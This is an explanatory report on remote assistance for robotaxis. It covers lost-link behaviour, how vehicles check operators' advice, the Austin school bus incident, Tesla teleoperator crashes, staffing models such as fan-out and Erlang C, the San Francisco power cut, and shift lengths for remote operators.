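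In either case, the vehicle first has to detect that the link has failed, which it can do by checking for a regular signal and treating a long enough gap as a failure. If the time limit is too short, every brief interruption causes a stop, but if it is too long, a remotely driven vehicle keeps moving with no one in control. At 30 mph, a vehicle with a one-second limit and firm braking would stop about 28 metres from where it received the last signal.

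The companies describe similar responses to a lost link:

- Waymo's cars can continue driving until they find an appropriate place to pull over. If one of its operations centres fails, another takes over its requests.
- Motional's vehicles move to a safe position or stay in one, and come to a controlled stop.
- Nuro's vehicles automatically "come to a safe state" after a total loss of connection.
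- Zoox's robotaxis can drive without a connection and can pull over by themselves.

Aurora's trucks pull off the freeway if a request goes unanswered, and the company also has plans for keeping its service running during network failures. Tesla's letter does not describe what happens if the link fails while an operator is driving. The car would be moving at no more than 10 mph, so it could stop within a few metres. But it might stop somewhere dangerous, especially if the operator had taken control to move it out of a bad position.

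The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey points out that these plans assume a vehicle can reach a safe place without guidance. This is a reasonable concern, because a vehicle that has just asked for help may not understand its surroundings well enough to find one. In many cases it will, as when a car that is unsure whether cones close its lane can still stay where it is or pull in behind them. The assumption is weakest when the vehicle needs help to leave the place where it has stopped.

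Braking to a halt is a poor response to a lost connection on a railway level crossing, in a fast lane, in a tunnel or in front of a fire station. It is usually safer there for the vehicle to continue a short distance. This requires an automatic system that can still drive, whereas an emergency stop needs only brakes. Some drones cannot stop and have to follow a flight plan prepared in advance.

Much of the planning for road vehicles also has to happen before the link fails. A vehicle under remote control should not enter a level crossing unless there is room beyond it that the vehicle can reach without the operator. This applies Brettin and colleagues' proposal to allow remote operation only where the vehicle can reach a safe stop by itself. Such a rule would leave some vehicles waiting for a recovery crew when a remote driver could probably have moved them.

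A network failure can also affect many vehicles at once. If every robotaxi in a district stops when it loses its connection, they may block streets that emergency vehicles need, and remote staff can't move them until the network returns. Vehicles that can finish their trips without a connection avoid much of this problem, but they still can't get remote help during the failure.

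## When the person gets it wrong

A remote operator with a clear picture and a fast link can still make a mistake. An assistant may give the vehicle wrong information or suggest a blocked path, and a remote driver may steer badly. Robotaxi companies guard against bad advice mainly by having the vehicle's own software check the advice before acting on it.

### How a vehicle checks an instruction

Companies keep the details of these checks private, but any check on a suggested path needs roughly the same steps. Suppose an agent draws a path for a stopped robotaxi around a parked van.

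1. The software confirms that the instruction is recent and that the car can follow it, for example that no bend is tighter than the car can turn.
2. It moves an outline of the car along the line and looks for detected objects in the strip of road the outline covers, with some margin on each side.
3. It predicts where cyclists, pedestrians and other vehicles will be when the car reaches each part of the strip.
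4. It accepts the path, adjusts it, waits or rejects it.
5. It keeps checking while the car moves, and brakes if something enters the strip.

If the path around the van is 12 metres long and the car drives it at 3 metres per second, the car needs four seconds. The software might also require a gap of two seconds before anyone else arrives. A cyclist 25 metres away, riding at 5 metres per second, will reach the path in five seconds, which is one second too soon, so the car waits. Once the cyclist has passed, the same path passes the check. If a pedestrian is standing in the path and doesn't move, the car has to reject that path and request another.

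This check is useful because the sensors provide evidence independent of the agent. Glare on the video may hide a bollard from the agent while the car's lidar measures it clearly. The car would hit the bollard only if both the agent and the sensors missed it.

Sensors miss things, especially small or thin ones. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* reports that Tesla's driving system drove into a thin metal chain across a car park entrance in Austin in September 2025, and did the same in Dallas in May 2026. In Electrek's account, no remote operator was involved in either crash. But if an agent had suggested a path through either entrance, the same software would probably have checked the path and approved it.

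A wrong answer to a question is harder to catch than a wrong path, because the vehicle sent the question when its software could not settle the matter. As an invented example, suppose the software estimates a 50% chance that a school bus has its signals on, and agents answer this question correctly 98% of the time. After an agent answers "No", the chance that the signals are on is still 2%. If the software's initial estimate had been 90%, the same answer would leave a chance of about 16%.

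The software could reasonably reject the agent's answer in the second case, since it has strong evidence of its own. In the first case, it has no such evidence. Even a 2% chance that the signals are on may be too high, though. If driving past a loading school bus is 1,000 times as bad as waiting unnecessarily, the car should go only when that chance is below about 0.1%.

A San Francisco incident from January 2024 probably shows both what the check catches and what it misses. *Report 30270-6981* (2024), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, describes a Waymo car that stopped at a red light and then started forward while the light was still red. As it entered the intersection, it detected a moped on the cross street and braked. The moped's rider braked too, fell on the wet road and slid to a stop in front of the car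 without touching it.

Waymo's filing does not mention the incorrect remote command that Koopman says caused the car to start moving. If Koopman is right, the software accepted a wrong answer about the light but then detected the moped without help.

### The school bus in Austin

The best-documented mistake by a remote assistant happened in Austin, Texas, at about 7:55 am on January 12, 2026. The NTSB describes it in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

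A school bus had stopped in the right westbound lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing, and it had extended two stop arms, the folding signs on the driver's side that tell other traffic to stop. The road has two through-lanes in each direction, with no divider between the two directions. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a bus showing these signals. It was daylight and the weather was clear.

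An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus coming the other way. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in an adjacent lane. The Waymo car sent its remote assistance team the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Before anyone answered, a fourth vehicle drove past in the lane to the Waymo car's right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car then passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it did the same. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody crashed.

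The car had stopped where it should and would presumably have stayed there if the agent had answered "Yes". It moved off after the agent answered "No", so its software either treated the answer as decisive or had too little evidence of its own to outweigh it.

The NTSB has not explained why the agent answered as they did. The prompt's wording may have contributed, because it asks both whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are on. "No" to either question produces the same reply, so the reply doesn't show which one the agent meant. Other drivers may also have misled the agent, since at least one went past the bus while the request was open. Or the agent may not have seen the lights and stop arms clearly. Knowing what the agent's screen showed, and how long the agent looked at it, would help to settle this.

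The agent who made this mistake was in Michigan, so neither an overseas connection nor a foreign worker's unfamiliarity with American school buses can explain it. This matters to the argument about Waymo's centres in the Philippines, which have a slower link to the cars than its American centres do. The agent only needed to know whether the lights were flashing, not what Texas law required. But one error cannot show that agents in both countries are equally accurate. That would take error rates for each centre on similar questions.

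#### The other school bus incidents

Waymo cars had passed stopped school buses many times before, and at least some of those cases had a different cause. NHTSA began investigating in October 2025 after a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus, then drove around the front of it near pupils who were getting off (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

Waymo gave its explanation in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, which it filed with NHTSA in December 2025. Its software includes features that keep the car from obstructing priority vehicles, such as buses. In August 2025 Waymo released a version that changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. As a result, some cars that had stopped for a school bus calculated that they were in its way and drove on. Waymo corrected this in all 3,067 affected cars by November 17 and knew of 12 traffic citations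 connected with it.

The January 12 incident came eight weeks after that correction. The car stayed where it was until a person answered, so correcting how the software decides when to move out of a bus's way would not have prevented the incident. By then the Austin school district had counted about two dozen incidents, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that the NTSB later added another incident, from March 25, to its investigation. So far the NTSB has described a remote agent's part only in the January 12 incident.

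In November 2026 NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 Waymo cars to find out whether the software correction was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the correction. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The query will also examine what caused the later incidents, so it may reveal whether wrong answers from remote agents contributed to any others.

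#### Waymo's defence and Koopman's criticism

Waymo acknowledged in its recall report that passing a stopped school bus may increase the risk of a collision compared with staying still. It also said that no collisions occurred and that the sensors used to detect and avoid people kept working throughout. In a statement reported by Claims Journal, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the company was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers.

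Working sensors reduce the danger, but they cannot detect a child hidden by the bus. A child who runs out at 3 metres per second crosses a lane 3.5 metres wide in about 1.2 seconds. Even if a car reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it needs about 2.2 seconds to stop from 25 mph. From 10 mph it needs about one second. The NTSB's preliminary account does not give the speed at which the Waymo car passed the bus.

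In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman disputes Peña's comparison with human drivers. Koopman roughly calculates that Waymo's record for this violation is perhaps ten times worse than theirs. Five human drivers passed the same bus on January 12, but that doesn't settle the matter, because comparing the rates would require knowing how often each group meets a stopped school bus and correctly waits.

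Koopman wrote before the NTSB disclosed the agent's answer, and mainly criticises how Waymo responded to the earlier incidents. Koopman writes that Waymo had twice tried and failed to fix the problem, and had refused the school district's request to stop operating while school buses were running. It could also have put safety drivers in the cars or used bus-tracking apps to route them away from buses. These measures look more attractive now that the agent's mistake is public, because they would work whether the software or a person was at fault.

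### Crashes with a remote driver at the controls

Tesla's remote operators sometimes drive its cars, and crash reports describe them hitting fixed objects. Tesla had always redacted the crash descriptions in its reports as confidential business information, but in May 2026 it released them for all 17 robotaxi crashes it had recorded by then, according to TechCrunch's *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators*. Two of the crashes involved remote driving, and Electrek later found a third.

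| Date and place | Why the car needed help | What it hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | It would not move forward | A metal fence, after mounting the kerb | 8 mph |
| January 2026, Austin | The safety monitor requested help with navigation | A temporary construction barricade | 9 mph |
| May 2026, Houston | It had stopped on a dead-end road | A tree stump on a grassy slope | 2 mph |

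In the first two crashes, a safety monitor, an employee who rides in the car to watch over it, had asked for the help. The monitor in the July crash had minor injuries and did not go to hospital, according to *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes*. The January crash scraped the front left wing and tyre. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* adds that neither car was carrying passengers.

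All three cars were within Tesla's 10 mph limit for direct control. The limit made the crashes less severe but still left little time to avoid them. At 9 mph a car travels about four metres a second, so a remote driver who first notices a barricade from five metres away has 1.2 seconds before hitting it. A one-second reaction uses most of that time, and any delay on the link uses some of the rest. Neither the cars' own safety systems nor the monitors on board prevented the crashes.

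The Houston crash is harder to classify. In NHTSA's *Report 13781-15395* (2026), Tesla describes the car as "being supported remotely" and says a "remote assistance operator" continued to recover it after it had entered the slope. Elsewhere in the form, Tesla listed the car's driver or operator as "Remote". Electrek concludes that the operator was driving, which is the most natural reading. But if the operator was only suggesting a path, the car's own check also missed the stump.

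Tesla describes the stump as hidden, so a more skilful operator might have hit it too. The more avoidable mistake was probably taking the car onto the grass. Video often makes slopes hard to see, and long grass can hide objects from cameras as well as from people.

In the late-November newsletter article *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026) counts five crashes in which a Tesla remote operator was driving. In four of them, according to the crash descriptions, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself. Three of the five match the crashes in the table. The other two are more recent, and the only source for them here is Motorhead's reading of the reports.

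The official form makes such crashes easy to miss. In two of the five cases, Tesla did not mark a remote operator on the form. These must be the two Austin crashes, since Electrek found that the Houston crash was the first Tesla had coded as remote. Tesla reported in all five cases that its automated driving system was engaged. A researcher who searched only for forms marked "Remote" would find three of the crashes and miss the two at the highest known speeds.

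### Why the crashes do not give a rate

Tesla does not disclose how often its operators take direct control, so crash reports cannot show how risky remote driving is. Five crashes would mean that one attempt in ten ended in a crash if operators had taken control 50 times, but only one in 1,000 if they had done so 5,000 times.

Electrek points out that every remote intervention in a Tesla crash report ended in a collision. This follows from how the data are collected, because a successful intervention does not lead to a crash report.

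By a rough comparison, Tesla's robotaxis have very likely crashed more often per mile when driven remotely than during the rest of their service. Motorhead counts 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes since July 2025, and remote drivers were at the controls in about 12% of them. Tesla describes direct control as a rare last resort at no more than 10 mph, so remote driving must account for far less than 12% of the distance its cars cover.

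But miles are a poor measure of this work. Remote drivers take over only where the software is stuck, often near kerbs and barriers, and may move a car just a few metres. A fairer measure would be crashes per recovery, compared with the rate when an employee travels to a stuck car and moves it from the driver's seat.

Remote advice is even harder to find in crash data than remote driving. Motorhead reviewed more than 2,700 crash reports that Waymo and Zoox have filed since 2021 and found none that described a remote operator driving. That fits the companies' statements that their staff only advise, but it does not show that their advice never contributed to a crash. If Koopman is right about the moped in San Francisco, Waymo's report of that incident left out the command that set the car moving.

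A mistake that does not lead to a crash may never become public. Austin's school buses have cameras that record vehicles passing their stop arms, which Koopman says is the main reason most of the school bus reports come from Austin. In Atlanta, reports have depended on people who happened to be watching. Other cities may have had similar incidents that nobody recorded.

A remote agent can also appear in an accident report without having made a mistake. In the Santa Monica case, the agent became involved only after the car had hit the child.

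### Which fix suits which mistake

| Mistake | Known cases | Can the vehicle catch it? | Most promising fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact | Austin school bus; probably the San Francisco red light | Rarely, if the software was undecided | Neutral questions, a second answer, staying stopped by default |
| Wrong path | No clear public case | Usually, if the sensors detect the obstacle | A strict check on the path |
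| Poor control | Tesla's fence and barricade crashes | Only if the vehicle can overrule the driver | Automatic braking, lower speeds, practice |

The lack of a clear public case of a wrong path is weak evidence that the onboard check works. It could equally mean that companies have not reported cases where the check failed.

#### Better questions

Waymo could have split the Austin prompt into separate questions about whether the red lights were flashing and whether a stop arm was out. The agent would then have had to look for each signal. The car could also have compared each answer with what its own cameras detected, which it cannot do with a single "No" about the whole scene.

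Adding "I can't tell" as a third answer would also help. An agent who can only choose "Yes" or "No" must give a definite answer even when the picture is unclear, and the vehicle receives no sign of the doubt. The extra questions might take a few more seconds, but that hardly matters when the car has already stopped for a bus.

#### A second answer

A company could also send the question to a second agent. In the earlier example, one "No" left a 2% chance that the bus's signals were on. A second "No" from another agent who is also right 98% of the time would cut this to about 0.04%, below the threshold of 0.1%.

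That figure assumes the agents' mistakes are unrelated, which is unlikely. Both would see the same video, with the same glare, and read the same badly worded question. The second agent should at least not see the first one's answer, and ideally should start from a different camera view.

Having a second agent answer each request also takes more staff. During San Francisco's power cut in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, according to the statement in The Verge's *Waymo explains Saturday’s self-driving shutdown in San Francisco*. The cars' requests for confirmation caused a backlog, which would have been much worse if every request had needed two agents.

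A company can limit the extra work by requiring a second answer only when the first would let the car move into danger. Under that rule, a second agent would have had to confirm the "No" that the first agent gave in Austin, but not a "Yes", which would have kept the car where it was.

#### Staying stopped by default

A stricter rule would keep the car stopped for as long as its software detects that a school bus may be showing its signals, regardless of a remote agent's answer. This would probably have prevented the Austin mistake, provided the software still assigned a high enough probability to the signals being on. A bus usually finishes loading within a few minutes, so the wait would be short.

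The rule works badly when the software is wrong for a long time. A car might wait behind an empty school bus parked for the day, or stay stopped because of a red reflection in its windows, and the agent could do nothing. The company would need a time limit after which a senior agent could override the software or a crew could go to the car.

A stopped car can itself be a hazard. During the San Francisco power cut, driverless cars stood in intersections and active lanes. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith sees this as a reason to add a minimum standard to SAE's definition of a minimal risk condition, so that not every stop would qualify. Refusing an agent's advice by default is therefore safest when the car is already in a place where it can wait, such as in front of a loading school bus, where the law requires traffic to stop.

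#### Retraining and limits on remote drivers

Retraining is most useful when an operator lacks a skill. Remote drivers can use a simulator with realistic delay and a narrow view to practise moving a car out of a dead end or around a barricade. Retraining is less likely to help an agent who already knows what a school bus's signals look like and overlooked them once. If the prompt or the picture caused the mistake, the next agent may repeat it.

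A company can find out which explanation is right by mixing recorded scenes with known answers into its agents' normal work. If one agent often gets the school bus question wrong, that agent needs training, but if many agents sometimes get it wrong, the company should change the question or the display. The results would also give the company an error rate it could publish.

The most direct fix for remote driving is to let the vehicle override its driver. Under the "shared control" that Hans and Walter describe, a Tesla would have braked for the fence and the barricade as long as its sensors detected them. But a car may need a remote driver because its software wrongly detected an obstacle and stopped. If the automatic brake responds to the same false detection, the remote driver cannot move the car either.

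Tesla could let the remote operator override the brake only at walking pace. The car would then stop within about half a metre of receiving the operator's command, though it would also keep moving during the delay on the link. A slow car can still hit something, as one hit the stump in Houston, but that collision was at 2 mph, caused no injuries and left the car not needing a tow.

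## How many vehicles one person can serve

Remote operation saves money only if each person can look after several vehicles. Careful work lowers that number, because studying the scene for longer or getting a second answer from a colleague takes staff time. A company therefore has to estimate how much help its vehicles will need on an ordinary day and how much more they might need on a bad one.

### Fan-out

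Researchers use the term fan-out for the number of machines one person can serve without their performance falling below a set level. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after a person stops attending to it. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to get it working properly again. Each robot takes up this share of the person's time:

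attention demand = interaction time ÷ (interaction time + neglect time)

Fan-out is one divided by that share:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

If a robotaxi needs 30 seconds of help after every 59 and a half minutes of driving itself, one person could in theory serve 120 such cars, because each takes up 30 of the 3,600 seconds in an hour. A remote driver who steers continuously can serve only one vehicle.

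Under the formula, fan-out rises if requests are rarer or quicker to answer. Olsen and Goodrich warn that one improvement can undo the other. A robot that accepts elaborate instructions may run longer by itself, but the person gains nothing if the instructions take too long to write. Slowing a robot down also lengthens its neglect time, because it reaches obstacles less often, but it gets less done. People who distrust a robot also step in before it needs them. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) applies the same reasoning to the time a robot leaves its operator free to spend on other robots.

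### Adding the waits

The basic formula assumes that help starts the moment a machine needs it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time machines spend waiting:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Without waiting, this gives the same answer as before. Waiting time includes the time a machine spends in a queue while the operator deals with another one, and the time it needs help before the operator notices. If the robotaxi waits 10 seconds in a queue and 20 seconds unnoticed, the fan-out falls from 120 to about 60.

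Cummings and Mitchell measured these waits with 12 people, most of them with military or flying experience. Each supervised four simulated attack drones in two half-hour sessions. The software gave some participants only a text timetable. For others, it armed and fired the weapons unless the person objected. Interactions took 82 seconds on average and queueing took 35 seconds, but drones spent 264 seconds waiting for someone to notice them. Including the waits lowered the estimated fan-out by 36% with the most automated software and by up to 67% with the other versions.

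One version was meant to help by forecasting busy periods and suggesting schedule changes, but its users became absorbed in improving the schedule and lost track of the drones. Only three people tried each version, so the percentages are rough.

The revised formula probably overstates how much queues reduce fan-out. While one drone queues, the operator is helping another, so the wait takes up the drone's time but not the operator's. When nobody has noticed a problem, the operator loses time too, since Cummings and Mitchell recorded this kind of delay only when the operator was doing nothing else. They present the formula as an upper limit on fan-out, not as a prediction of how many machines a person can actually control.

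When a robotaxi requests help, an agent should notice soon, but each request may come from a street the agent doesn't know. Cummings and Mitchell include the time agents need to get their bearings in interaction time, and could not measure it separately. If it adds 20 seconds to a 30-second answer, the robotaxi's fan-out drops from 120 to 72.

### Sharing a queue

Waymo's agents take requests from a shared queue, so the number of agents needed depends on the total amount of work. If 3,000 vehicles each send one request an hour and each request takes 30 seconds to answer, that makes 25 hours of work every hour, enough to keep 25 people constantly busy.

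Twenty-five agents would not be enough, though, because requests arrive at random. In some minutes, more arrive than the agents can handle, and without spare capacity the agents never catch up. The Erlang C formula, which call centres use to plan staffing, gives the chance that a request has to wait. The table applies it to this example, assuming that requests arrive independently and vary in length around the 30-second average.

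| Agents on duty | Requests that have to wait | Average wait for those requests |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 78% | 30 seconds |
| 30 | 25% | 6 seconds |
| 35 | 4% | 3 seconds |

Sharing one queue among the agents greatly reduces waiting. If the company instead gave each of 30 agents a separate queue of 100 requests an hour, the agents would be just as busy, but 83% of requests would have to wait, for three minutes on average. One agent would often have several cars waiting while another had none.

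A surge can still overwhelm a shared queue. If every car sent five times as many requests, answering them all would take 125 people. Seventy agents could answer only 8,400 of the 15,000 requests an hour. Cars send no new requests while they wait, so the queue would eventually stop growing, but by then about 1,300 cars would be waiting, each for more than nine minutes.

### Two estimates for a whole country

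*Non-Technological Challenges for the Remote Operation of Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2020) uses the Erlang C formula to estimate how many remote operators the United States would need if every vehicle drove itself. About 25 million vehicles are on U.S. roads in the busiest hour. The table gives some of the estimates, which allow for two 12-hour shifts a day and days off.

| Time between requests, per vehicle | Staff if help takes 1 minute | Staff if help takes 10 minutes |
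|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.4 million | 14.4 million |
| 44 hours | 34,000 | 331,000 |
| 397 hours | 4,100 | 37,500 |

The number of vehicles one person can serve depends almost entirely on how often vehicles need help and for how long. Tightening the target for unanswered requests from one in 100 hours to one in a billion added only 6.3% to the staff, because the pool was large enough for random peaks and troughs in demand to mostly cancel out.

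Nobody outside the companies knew how often driverless vehicles needed help, so Goodall used the rate at which test cars in California left automated mode. Waymo's did so once every 44 hours in 2017 and once every 397 hours in 2018. This is a poor measure of how often cars request help, because it leaves out the requests Waymo's cars send when the software could continue without help.

In *Beyond safety drivers*, Hampshire, Bao and colleagues (2020) assumed that a tenth of American vehicles were driverless and that each needed ten minutes of help once every 11,000 miles. In their model, the New York area would need 103 remote drivers at the busiest time and Rochester would need 15. New York has about 14 times Rochester's traffic but needs only seven times the staff, which is another benefit of a large shared queue.

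They also calculated that one remote driver could replace about 14,840 human drivers, but their other figures suggest far fewer. They expect roughly 17,000 requests in the busiest hour, which at ten minutes each would occupy about 2,800 people. Dividing the year's driverless miles among them gives each person the mileage of about 5,500 ordinary drivers. The figure per employee would be lower still, because it takes several employees to fill one post day and night.

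Hampshire and colleagues tested what happens when requests for help come in clusters. If a fallen tree blocks a road, the first car may need help, and so may the cars behind it. With strongly clustered requests, the New York area needed 122 remote drivers instead of 103, an increase of 18%.

Goodall also modeled an emergency, in which people fleeing a terrorist attack added a million vehicles to the busiest hour. On the night shift, 57% of requests had to wait, but only for eight seconds on average. This result offers limited reassurance because the extra vehicles increased night traffic by only about 6%, and each still needed help only once every 397 hours. Hampshire and colleagues likewise kept the average number of requests the same and changed only their timing. Neither model includes an event that makes thousands of vehicles need help much more often than usual.

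### What a staffing ratio leaves out

In February 2026 Waymo had 3,000 vehicles and about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time, or about 43 vehicles per agent on duty. Rivers put the fleet at 4,488 vehicles at the end of November, so the ratio has probably changed. The whole workforce is larger than 70, contrary to some news reports, because filling 70 posts around the clock takes about 300 people working 40 hours a week.

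The ratio of 43 to one does not measure how often the cars need help. If the whole fleet is on the road and the agents spend half their time answering requests, each car gets 1.4 answers an hour when an answer takes 30 seconds, but only one every seven hours when it takes five minutes. If the agents are busy only 5% of the time with five-minute requests, each car gets help about once in three days of continuous driving. A company may also keep extra agents for emergencies, which makes its cars look more dependent on people than they are.

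Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, disclosed more. In November 2023 its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wrote that its cars were getting remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time, which corresponds to a fan-out of 25 to 50. Cruise said it had roughly one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars, which left spare capacity for busy periods.

None of the seven companies that Senator Markey wrote to in 2026 gave a comparable figure. They offered several reasons:

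- Waymo's letter calls the raw number of requests "not material" to how well its system performs, because the cars resolve most requests before an agent answers. Waymo also considers the figures trade secrets that would show competitors how its engineering is progressing.
- May Mobility replied that its rate changes constantly as the technology improves, and that companies have no standard way of counting, so comparisons could mislead.
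- Nuro feared that details of its operations could expose security weaknesses or private information.
- Aurora wrote only that the frequency varies.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argues that lawmakers and regulators need to know how often vehicles get remote help so they can judge the risks, and that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy. It finds Tesla's silence on this especially worrying because Tesla's staff can drive the cars remotely.

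The companies are right that a count of requests alone would mislead. A cautious car that sends many unnecessary requests may be safer than a less cautious one that sends few, and a public ranking could push companies to make their cars send fewer. These problems are reasons to publish more than a count. Waymo already records requests by city and time of day, and it could publish how many requests a person answered, how many answers changed what the car did, and how often a car waited more than a minute. Regulators could set the definitions, which would meet May Mobility's objection.

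The trade-secret argument is weaker. A competitor might learn how good Waymo's software is from these figures, but not how to build it. The figures would also let outsiders check Waymo's statement that its rate of requests has fallen "materially".

### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and left Waymo cars waiting at dark intersections. At first the cars mostly handled the outage. A Waymo manager told city supervisors that as it continued into the evening, more cars requested confirmation before crossing and the agents fell behind, The Voice of San Francisco reported.

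Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these confirmation requests as a precaution when it had far fewer cars. They worked well in smaller outages, but Waymo didn't change the rule as its fleet grew, so one power cut could produce requests from hundreds of cars at once.

The total work may not have been very large. If each of the 7,000 or so dark signals that Waymo's cars crossed had required a 30-second confirmation, the work would have taken 58 hours, or 50 minutes for 70 agents. But the requests came in what Waymo calls a "concentrated spike", and agents also had to serve other cities. The cars may have sent repeated requests, or the answers may have taken longer than usual. Stopped cars also add to congestion, which can create new situations that need help. Waymo has not published the number of requests or the waiting times, so outsiders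 can't tell which of these mattered most.

Calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders also backed up at the same time. The city's emergency dispatchers called it 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including one at the substation. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo counted 62 cars that its roadside staff or tow trucks had to retrieve. First responders moved two more.

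Waymo cars made more than 1,500 stops of at least two minutes, a figure that some reports mistake for the number of stalled cars. A company spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 Waymo cars entered the area, so some must have stopped more than once.

Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the episode looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. That seems largely right, because the cars did what Waymo had designed them to do, and Waymo could have suspended the service before the queue built up. Waymo told supervisors that it had kept the service running so that passengers could finish their trips, but it could have let them finish while not accepting new trips.

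#### What Waymo changed

Waymo marks blacked-out areas so that its cars send fewer requests. It told the supervisors that it had also revised its response to outages, trained more hotline staff, introduced a system for handling the most urgent problems first, and improved its ability to bring in extra people. It would not disclose how many people it had added or its ratio of agents to cars.

Reducing the number of requests is probably the most effective of these changes. In the earlier example of a fivefold surge, the company would need either at least 55 more agents within minutes, most of whom would have nothing to do on a normal day, or about half as many requests. Ideally, one person would confirm the power cut once for the whole district, which takes no longer for 800 cars than for one. But the cars would then lose a check at each intersection, and a single wrong answer would affect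 all of them.

Software changes also work best against the kind of emergency that prompted them. Cars that handle dark traffic lights well may still all need help after an earthquake, a flood or a faulty map update. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood therefore wanted Waymo to have many more staff available in emergencies. A cheaper safeguard is to put fewer cars on the road when agents become too busy. Zoox monitors how busy its staff are and, when necessary, reduces the number of robotaxis, calls in more people or moves requests to another centre. Reducing the number of cars works only if the company acts early, because a car already waiting for help at an intersection will keep blocking the road until an agent responds.

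Mahmood also questioned Waymo's use of agents in the Philippines. Waymo's Chinmay Jain replied that the agents' location had made no difference that night. The evidence supports Jain on the delays, since a link delay of a tenth of a second is trivial compared with a wait of several minutes. Having centres in several places may help, because a local disaster is unlikely to affect them all. But when cities share a pool of agents, a power cut in San Francisco can make a car in Phoenix wait longer for help.

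Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that at a public conference in January, Waymo would not tell state officials the number of stops. Waymo argued that the number was a trade secret until a judge reprimanded it. The number has since helped the city understand what happened, and it is hard to see what a competitor could have gained from it.

### Busy shifts and quiet ones

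A staffing calculation that counts every hour of an agent's time equally doesn't account for fatigue. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. At that limit, the 25 hours of work in the earlier example would require 36 agents. Cummings and Mitchell also note that people with too little to do become bored and complacent, which can reduce their awareness.

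A company that keeps 70 agents on duty when there is enough work for 25 has some protection against a surge in requests, but its agents are busy only 36% of the time. It can give spare agents other work that they can drop at once, such as reviewing recorded requests. It can also keep trained people on call, but they need time to log in and would probably be ready only after a sudden queue had formed.

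Four of the seven companies described their shifts to Senator Markey.

| Company | Shift | Breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 12 hours, day or night, three or four days a week | Lunch and other breaks, away from the workstation |
| May Mobility | About 7 hours of active work | 10 minutes for every 75 worked, plus 30 minutes for lunch |
| Tesla | 7.5 hours of active work, at most five days in a row | Two of 15 minutes, plus 30 minutes for lunch |
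| Waymo | Typically 9 hours, including overnight | Agents can log out when tired |

Aurora's shifts are the longest, and its night shifts are the most worrying because trucks on a freeway at 3 am may send few requests. A specialist could wait for hours and then have to understand an unusual road closure quickly. Goodall notes that twelve-hour shifts are common in emergency services, and they mean fewer handovers and more days off. But a reviewer of the paper suggested that remote operators might need shorter shifts and more frequent breaks, because the job combines long quiet periods with decisions that affect safety.

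May Mobility's schedule fits the research on sustained attention better than Waymo's approach does. Hampshire and colleagues cite work in which people who had to stay vigilant under stress became slower and less accurate. Regular breaks interrupt that decline before the person notices it. Waymo relies more on agents to recognise their own fatigue, although its software makes stopping easy by sending their work to someone else. During a surge, an agent who sees hundreds of cars waiting may be reluctant to log out. Waymo also measures agents partly by how long they take over each request, which could add to the pressure.

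None of this research followed remote assistants through a full shift. Cummings and Mitchell's sessions lasted half an hour, and much of the other evidence comes from air traffic control and laboratory tasks. The companies log every session, so they could study full shifts by comparing error rates in the first and last hours, and on busy and quiet nights.

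## Delivery robots, farm machines and robots in disaster zones

A delivery robot at walking pace moves less than a metre during a half-second delay, so a person can steer it remotely much more easily than a car at road speed. A photograph in Caplin News' *‘It’s kind of adorable’* shows a remote operator steering a robot with a gaming controller and several camera views. The robot can also usually stop where it is without another vehicle running into it. Tractors are heavy, but they are also slow and usually work away from people.

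### Speed and weight

Starship, one of the largest delivery robot companies, states on an older page that its robots weigh about 80 lb (36 kg) without cargo and travel at about 4 mph. At that speed, an empty robot has slightly less kinetic energy than a walking adult. A two-tonne car at 30 mph has about 3,000 times as much kinetic energy as the robot.

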